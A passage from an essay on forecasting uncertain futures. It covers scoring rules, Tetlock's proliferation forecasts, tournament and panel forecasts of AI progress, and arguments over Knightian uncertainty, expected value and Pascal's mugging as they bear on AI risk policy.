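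The area under that curve is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, counting ties as half. In the example of the hundred inventions, Ben and Carla both score 0.875 and Anna scores 0.5. Carla's bad calibration doesn't lower her score, because the area depends only on the order of the forecasts.

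The proliferation specialists' accuracy was 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

| Candidate | Tested a weapon | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
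| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

On average, generalists also ranked the three countries that went on to test nuclear weapons higher than the others, but they put Pakistan only two points above Iraq. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, and North Korea took nine years.

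Sceptics can object that most of the questions were easy, since countries such as Sweden were obvious to rule out. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They reply that specialists keep their lead even if only the three countries that tested count as hard questions. This is a poor test, because someone who gave every country 100% would win on those three alone. The lead also survives when Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria are added, which is a fairer test.

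The difference between nuclear proliferation and border changes is a better reason for caution. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps where causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. By 1997 physicists had known for half a century what a nuclear bomb requires, so a specialist could check which countries had the means and a motive to build one. Borders change for too many local reasons to be forecast this way. Forecasting an invention that nobody has built may be more like forecasting border changes, because nobody knows what steps building it requires.

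### What the low forecasts were worth

The study also provides something like an error rate for dismissals, which the counts of technology forecasts lack. When proliferation specialists gave an event less than a 50% chance, it happened 2% of the time (18 of 792 forecasts), compared with 4% for generalists. For forecasts about borders, the rates were 9% for specialists and 10% for generalists, so the error rate depended mostly on the subject rather than on expertise.

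These rates call for caution because "less than 50%" is a broad definition of a dismissal, and all 18 of the specialists' misses concern the same three countries. A bigger problem is that forecasters could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round down to zero if the probability felt closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. A zero could mean 4% or one in a million, and much of the argument over contested futures is about which of those two probabilities someone who dismisses them can justify.

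Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their figures for longer periods by less than this formula implies, though the proliferation specialists came closest to it. The formula assumes a constant risk, which is debatable for borders and more so for an improving technology. Still, someone who gives a contested technology a modest chance in the next five years should check whether their 25-year figure is consistent with their five-year one.

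In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave it an average probability of 5%, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Forecasters who give a rare event the lowest probability will score best until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007. The specialists would have done worse in that case, with a logarithmic score of 3.21 against the others' 2.63.

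### A tournament that AI surprised

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity and related developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

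The next table covers forecasts of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and of results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It gives the probability each group assigned to what happened and the resulting logarithmic score.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
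|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

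In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. That made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have had more faith in the technologies they worked on, and these results can't distinguish between these explanations. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

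Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

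The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to decide whose views on the distant risks deserve more weight, but they found no significant link between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about the year 2100 than the least accurate quarter. This isn't strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the participants were close in skill, and 38 questions, some of them about the same trend, measure each person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real link. For now, a sceptic can't cite the superforecasters' good record on short-range geopolitical questions as a reason to accept their low estimates of distant risks, and the AI results don't establish that the worried participants were right either.

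### One surprise or four

Multiplying the four AI probabilities is valid only if the questions were independent. If they were, the superforecasters gave about one chance in 32,000 to all four outcomes and the experts gave about one in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of 65.

But the questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all of them. At the other extreme, suppose that if AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025, it is certain to do this well on the other three. The chance of all four results is then the chance of the gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the other group at 2.3%, a factor of 3.7. Someone who began by giving the two groups' views of AI equal probability should now give the experts' view between 79% and 98%. The right figure is probably closer to 79%, since the same language models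 took all the tests.

### Was 2.3% too low?

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and experts gave it 8.6%. Because AI did win gold, the superforecasters' logarithmic score was worse by ln(0.086/0.023), or about 1.3 units. Had AI not won, their score would have been better by only 0.07. The lower forecast therefore has the better expected score only if events of this kind happen less than 4.8% of the time.

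This result partly supports the advice against extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gave the gold one chance in a million would have a penalty of 13.8, against 3.77 for the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had already followed the weak form of that advice by giving the event a probability above zero and high enough to justify a small precaution against a large loss.

Whether they should have spread their credence more widely depends on which years they should have spread it over. Dividing the probability equally among the years from 2023 to 2100 gives 3.8% for the first three years, which would have beaten the superforecasters but not the experts. Ending the range at 2052 instead gives 10%, which would have beaten both. Nothing about the Olympiad favours either end date, so the second spread would have succeeded by luck.

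A general rule of expecting faster progress wouldn't have worked either, because it would have made the climate forecasts worse. Wider ranges in both directions would have helped with both subjects, and so would closer attention to the trend in each field, given how well the trend rule did. A single event doesn't show that the 2.3% was absurd, just as one reactor didn't prove Fermi's 10% wrong.

### Forecasts of AI since 2024

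People have sometimes forecast AI well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the year's results with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed at its start. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The forecasts were too high for a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%) and too low for one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They were also too low for the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Half of the respondents expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030, so they were unusually ready for fast progress, and they were forecasting only one year ahead.

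*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of the same name, known as LEAP, based on forecasts from 339 experts. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by then. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall.

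Most of LEAP's questions concern dates still in the future, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026. A best score can't fall, so the median forecast for 2030 was too low. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. On a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% for the same date, well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

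The errors were smaller on questions other than benchmarks. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article isn't a full count of LEAP's successes and failures.

He attributes his errors to his choice of trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. The new pace continued. Extending a trend still requires the forecaster to decide where it begins.

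Individual experts in LEAP may also have understated their uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' ranges and found that about half of the total variation was each expert's own uncertainty and half was disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, the combined range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. An expert who thought the other experts were equally well informed would have reason to widen their own range by about that much.

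A percentage in the panel's results is not always the probability of the event it seems to describe. The launch paper gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The answer would be 23% if every panellist were certain that 23% would choose it, but also if every panellist saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

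### Probabilities for a famous proof

Before 2026, several groups had estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

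In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, described by Todd, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed experts in August and September 2025, reported a median probability of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and another quarter above 81%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 18 people gave a combined probability of 26.8% that an AI would do it independently before 2030 (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024). Few of these groups were dismissing the idea by 2025, but if the Navier–Stokes solution is right, their central dates were many years too late.

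These forecasts are hard to score. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. A proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will resolve as "no" even if the proof is correct. Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but under LEAP's rules a 7% forecast for that date will score very well.

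The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports lower panel medians for 2030, 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Mayland suggests the rule may explain the difference. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of a solution by 2028, and the institute that judges solutions a 40% chance of accepting it by 2030, would answer 20%, but so would someone who expected prompt acceptance and doubted the AI. If the judging institute accepts a solution by 2030, both will get a logarithmic score of 1.6, and Mayland will get 0.9.

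A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The apparent solution came about 20 months later, from OpenAI rather than DeepMind. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic in this period, and that reading "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This adjustment is similar to the ones for nuclear and solar costs, and much smaller than a long history of false alarms about AI would have suggested.

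### Revisions that nobody can score yet

Forecasters have moved their dates for more capable AI throughout 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident", but they moved the dates sharply less than three months later.

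In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a result that was very unlikely under its model. One of the group's new methods keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate. Other methods extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

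A surprise of this size is a good reason to change a forecast, but it doesn't show that the new forecast is right. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. The group also says its analysis of why the model failed is preliminary.

Other people's revisions add less support than they would if they were independent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several, including those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many were responses to the same METR report, so if its estimate is wrong, they may all be wrong together, much as the forecasts on the tournament's four AI questions were.

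The prediction that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 can be scored once 2028 begins. If such AI arrives in time, a forecaster who gave it 65% will have a logarithmic score of 0.43 and one who gave it 35% will have 1.05, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores swap. But the group's forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and its members are urging companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, a missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

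## Refusing to give a probability, and acting anyway

When Lifland and colleagues found that events had outpaced their model, they began repairing it and published new dates. Some critics think nobody should publish such numbers at all. They see a bad forecasting record as a sign that nobody has the kind of knowledge that would make the probability of a contested future worth stating, not as a reason to raise or lower that probability.

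### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction behind this view comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting how often something has happened in similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases that can't be validly grouped with others, such as the prospects of a new kind of business, where people can only make estimates.

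Knight thought business owners form an estimate and also judge how far to trust it, and he didn't tell anyone to stop estimating. He explained profit as arising from uncertainty that nobody can insure against. Under his distinction, "10% by 2036" is a different kind of number from the share of bottles that burst.

John Kay and Mervyn King, two British economists, go further in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that in most important decisions people can't list all the possible outcomes, so they can't assign a probability to each. Kay and King would rather start by asking "What is going on here?" and look for plans that would work in many different futures. One of their examples is the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Estimates from President Obama's advisers ranged from around 40% to 95%. Obama complained that the probabilities disguised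 the uncertainty, called the question a coin flip and ordered the raid.

The spread in the advisers' estimates was a good reason not to rely on any one of them. But if the raid was worth ordering at 40%, it was also worth ordering at 95%, so Obama didn't need to know which adviser was right. He would have needed to know that only if one of them had made a good case for a probability as low as 1%.

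The point about unlisted outcomes is harder to answer. If a forecaster divides 100% among five outcomes and a sixth happens, all five probabilities were too high. The forecaster can reserve some probability for "none of these", but must then estimate the chance of outcomes nobody has thought of. A yes-or-no question avoids part of this problem, because "yes" and "no" cover every outcome. A planner who prepares for many developments still faces it, because they have to choose which developments to prepare for. Crow and Sarewitz also preferred resilience to prediction, but they still made rough forecasts.

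### Popper's proof

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had shown that long-range forecasts of human history are logically impossible. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, relies on Popper's argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The argument runs as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
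2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper considered the second step decisive and convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also gave a formal proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no predictor can predict its own future results.

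Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the idea with a conversation in the Stone Age. Somebody predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

The story works because the prediction includes a description of how the invention works, which many technology forecasts don't. "Somebody will build a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work" describes what the machine would do without explaining how it would work. Szilard had the principle of a chain reaction years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. The solar cost forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's test didn't specify which improvements engineers would find, yet the sizes of the errors followed a pattern. Popper's argument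 works against anyone who claims to know the content of a future discovery, but it doesn't rule out giving a probability that somebody will make one.

Masrani also distinguishes laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which can stop. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because they can rely on the law of gravitation. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting the climate and predicting AI differ only in degree. Masrani replies that they differ in kind, because climate scientists can use physical laws while AI forecasters have only trends.

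People have mistaken trends for laws. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

But the contrast with climate is less sharp than Masrani makes it. Future warming depends on emissions, which depend on the technologies people invent, and Popper's argument applies to those too. Climate scientists therefore predict the warming for each of several emission paths, and Popper accepted conditional predictions of this sort. AI forecasters can make them too, for example about what computing will cost if its price keeps falling. The AI forecast is weaker at the next step, because nobody understands how computing power produces intelligence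 nearly as well as physicists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

Masrani allows people to extend trends if they don't go arbitrarily far, and he considers it reasonable to forecast that the sun will not explode tomorrow. But he calls the forecast that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. Popper's proof can't support that verdict. If the arrival of AGI depends on knowledge nobody can predict, then so does its failure to arrive. Anyone who uses the proof to dismiss AGI is making the kind of forecast that Popper ruled out.

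### Numbers in public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more limited case in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no method of producing them is reliable.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Another is to deduce the probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise about human behaviour because he knows the suspect is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon and doesn't know which, so Holmes can count the possibilities.

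A reader commenting on an essay published by the Cosmos Institute gives a similar example. You can give each face of a symmetrical 1,500-sided die a chance of 1 in 1,500 without ever seeing one rolled. The probability follows from the symmetry, as it does from the busts for Holmes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave, so only personal judgement remains, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

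Tetlock's proliferation specialists ranked countries very well with no law of history to work from, so judgement isn't always worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill on very rare ones, where almost no amount of scoring can separate a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred independent disasters and another gives 0.1%. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the hundred happens. If the second is right, there is a 90% chance. Seeing none happen therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of extinction couldn't be scored at all if it happened, because nobody would be left to score them.

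This makes the low estimates as hard to check as the high ones. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If these estimates are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that leaving it alone is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate argument about legitimacy. A democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a probability that reasonable people reject doesn't meet that standard, especially when the restriction burdens some people much more than others. This objection would matter even if the probability were right. But a government that does nothing may also be exposing people to a danger they haven't accepted, so the argument doesn't automatically favour inaction.

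They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), develops this into a case for resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage from harms nobody foresaw. It also treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Resilience is attractive when it is cheap, but when a precaution is expensive or makes another danger worse, officials still have to judge whether the danger it guards against is likely enough to justify it.

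### Cowen and the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw what printing would lead to when it began. He therefore recommended responding to predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, rather than with counterarguments. He thought long arguments about AI tend to make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will keep working.

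He also argued that people cannot choose to keep things as they are, because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway. He thought a country that held back would face the upheaval without the benefits, perhaps with China in the lead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported work on making AI safe and had funded some.

Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten reduced Cowen's argument to what he called the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He also attacked the idea of counting scenarios and considered whether Cowen was treating anything unproven as false. He recalled doctors who found no study showing that the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public not to worry, even though they had no study showing that it couldn't.

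Alexander also asked what probability Cowen meant by calling the risk a "distant possibility", since the phrase could mean 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. He suspected that it let Cowen avoid saying the risk was zero while still telling people not to worry, without checking whether any one number would justify both.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cowen's response in *AI #6: Agents of Change*. Cowen called Alexander's summary "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his central point, that all this was happening anyway, and had left out Knightian uncertainty, the argument about China, and the possibility that people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander answered that these were obstacles to preventing the danger and had little bearing on whether it was real. If security officials care more about beating China than about the climate, and China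 keeps burning coal, that is a serious problem for climate policy, but not a reason to give it up. In *Open Thread 270*, Alexander acknowledged that the dispute was partly about whether he had misread the original post.

Cowen was at least partly misread, since he never wrote that uncertainty makes AI safe. A fairer reading is that he was objecting to people who follow a long chain of arguments to one particular future and then plan everything around it. That is good advice about detailed scenarios, but it is less comforting about a broad category such as catastrophe, which many different scenarios can lead to. If there are 200 possible scenarios with a probability of half a percent each, and 40 of them end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 20% even though every scenario is unlikely.

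Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. In the same post, he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and suggests that AI could help with other threats to humanity and prolong American power. Nobody can foresee these outcomes either if the long-run effects of a radical technology are unforeseeable.

His argument that the old stability is ending anyway is stronger, and it doesn't need agnosticism. It concerns how much a precaution would reduce the risk. If the chance of a disaster is 5% with AI and 4% without it, because other dangers would remain, then giving up AI removes only one percentage point of risk. But the argument requires at least a rough comparison of the two risks, which a radical agnostic says nobody can make.

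In April Cowen asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied that such a model wouldn't clarify much. He thought it was more important to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis, since most people who found it credible would agree to investigate it whether they gave it 10% or 90%. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reports that Cowen repeated the request on the EconTalk podcast, and that somebody opened a prediction market on whether he would accept by mid-October that such a model existed.

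Cowen (2023) also argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. That is a reasonable objection to particular policies, but it leaves open how low the probability would have to be for those policies to be unreasonable.

### Two ways to state a belief

Ngo thinks some of these disputes arise because people follow different norms when they state probabilities. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, he distinguishes "inside view norms", under which people report what their own model of the world implies, from "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for possible gaps in that model. Suppose you can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate. You would give such cooperation a probability near zero under inside view norms, but you might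 say 10, 20 or 30% under Knightian norms because you don't trust your imagination on the subject.

Ngo defends the adjustment by pointing out that a question about the distant future may be a bad question. Someone asking in 1923 whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years might not have known what to say about a future in which all humans are digital. Someone asking in 1823 whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have compared it with every science they knew and still missed computer science.

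The two habits can ruin a conversation. One person says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%. The other assumes this figure already allows for everything unforeseen and answers that nobody can predict the future that well, so they never discuss the reasons behind it. Ngo advises the first person to say instead, "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which describes the speaker's model and lets listeners make their own allowance for the unforeseen. Anyone who does give a number should say whether it includes that allowance.

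This is useful advice, but it doesn't settle how large the allowance should be or where that probability should go. Suppose a forecaster's model implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the forecaster reserves 60% for the possibility that the model is the wrong way to think about the question. Then 36% goes to catastrophe, 4% to no catastrophe and 60% to neither. Ngo admits that people, himself included, often add the reserved part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. The probability of catastrophe then comes out at 36% if the burden is on those who expect catastrophe, and 96% if it is on those who expect safety. He calls the practice unprincipled and would rather not report credences in such fields.

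As with model error generally, the result also depends on what you would believe without the model, a commenter on Ngo's post points out. Someone who half trusts a model that implies 90% ends up at 47.5% if they would otherwise say 5%, and at 85% if they would otherwise say 80%.

Another commenter asks people who invoke Knightian uncertainty to explain why a given subject is beyond prediction, so that others can examine the reasons. This seems fair, because nobody can check a claim that a subject "just feels unpredictable". A physicist, by contrast, can show why nobody can predict a pinball's path past a certain number of bounces.

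### What a decision reveals

People who refuse to state a probability still have to decide what to do. The main reply to them is that their decisions imply a rough probability. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly argues for acting on one's best chance of being right, even under immense uncertainty.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000. By the expected-value rule, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if no official has stated a number. If the government would pay 1 for it but not 20, it is acting as if the probability were between 0.1% and 2%.

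Rabi was doing this kind of arithmetic when he told Fermi that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. The arithmetic also shows why some disagreements about the probability don't matter. All the meanings Alexander suggested for "distant possibility" are above the 0.1% threshold, and so are the medians of both groups in the 2022 tournament. But if the precaution costs 10, the threshold rises to 1%, and the experts' 3% would justify it while the superforecasters' 0.38% would not.

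A government that turns down a precaution does not necessarily think the danger is improbable. It may doubt that the precaution would work, believe the money would save more lives elsewhere, or think it has no right to impose the burden.

In one well-known case, people's choices fit no single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Their first choice implies that red is more probable than black. Since yellow wins in both bets of the second pair, their second choice implies the opposite.

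Some economists and philosophers think these choices are a mistake. Others think they reflect a reasonable dislike of unknown odds, and conclude that a person's belief may be a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### When the probability is only a range

Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of the loss of 1,000 is between 0.01% and 10%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss between 0.1 and 100, while the precaution costs 1 for certain. The precaution breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, which is inside the range, so the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is worth its cost.

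One rule for such cases is to judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. The expected cost of doing nothing could be as high as 100, and the precaution costs 1, so this rule requires the precaution. Another rule permits any option that would be best under at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best if the probability is 0.01%, and the precaution is best if it is 10%, so this rule permits both.

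| Price of the precaution | Pays if the probability is above | Worst-case rule | Best under some probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% | Take it | Take it |
| 1 | 0.1% | Take it | Either |
| 50 | 5% | Take it | Either |
| 200 | 20% | Decline | Decline |

The rules agree when the price is so low or so high that the exact probability doesn't matter. The policy in the first row is the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour. In the two middle rows, the decision depends on the choice of rule, and the evidence about the danger gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

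Both rules have awkward consequences. The worst-case rule uses only the top of the range, so a single alarming theory that raises it from 10% to 50% also raises the acceptable price from 100 to 500. Someone who refuses to exclude any probability has a range from 0 to 100% and would have to pay almost 1,000. The permissive rule allows a government to decline the precaution at a price of 1 and buy it a year later for 50, even though only the price has changed.

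The worst-case rule doesn't always favour precautions. Suppose the precaution itself has a probability anywhere from 0 to 20% of causing a loss of 1,000. Its worst expected loss is then 201, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so the rule favours doing nothing. Cowen's warnings about China and lost benefits are claims that precautions could cause losses of their own. An opponent of AI and an opponent of regulation can both apply the rule and reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about which worst case is worse.

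Taking the middle of the range instead of choosing a rule still requires a choice of scale, as in the cube factory problem. The ordinary midpoint between 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which justifies a price of up to 50. The multiplicative midpoint, about 32 times the bottom and a thirty-second of the top, is 0.32%, which justifies a price of up to about 3.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

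If every future that nobody can exclude deserves attention, those with the highest stakes will soon crowd out the rest. Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use secret powers to save a trillion lives. You give this one chance in a quadrillion, so the expected benefit is a thousandth of a life. The stranger can easily promise more, and raises the number to a quintillion lives. If your probability stays the same, the expected benefit is now 1,000 lives, and you should apparently pay.

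The arithmetic also appears in serious work. Masrani reproduces a table from the second version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which estimates that between 10¹⁴ and 10⁴⁵ people and digital minds might live in the future, depending on whether life stays on Earth or spreads through the galaxy. With 10⁴⁵ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 100,000 lives on average. No evidence could confirm a change in risk that small. Masrani thinks expected values are what make longtermism seem compelling, and that listing six scenarios means "making a mistake six times rather than once".

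One answer to the mugger is to lower the probability as the promise grows. Chappell is inclined to do this, treating astronomical stakes in such cases as implying a proportionately negligible probability. If a promise to save ten times as many lives is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This answer has some justification beyond convenience, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a quintillion others.

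Applied strictly, the answer would make even true claims about enormous stakes very hard to believe. Someone who really could affect 10⁴⁵ lives would start with a probability of about one in 10⁴⁵, and would need about 150 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the claim is true than if it is false, to reach even odds. Chappell doesn't apply it that strictly. He finds the stakes in preventing human extinction much more credible than the mugger's, and accepts that others may not share that judgement.

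A simpler answer is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in a million. But one can divide a risk into smaller ones. If a dam can fail in a thousand separate ways, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, the chances add up to 1 in 10,000. Someone who ignores each of them will ignore a danger well above the cut-off. The rule works only if people apply it to the total, and they have to decide what belongs in the total.

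### What "above zero" leaves out

A probability above zero can't justify a precaution on its own. One in a billion is above zero, but it is a million times below the threshold in the example. Assuming a larger loss lowers the threshold, but this is the mugger's method, and it could equally justify a precaution against any future someone can describe.

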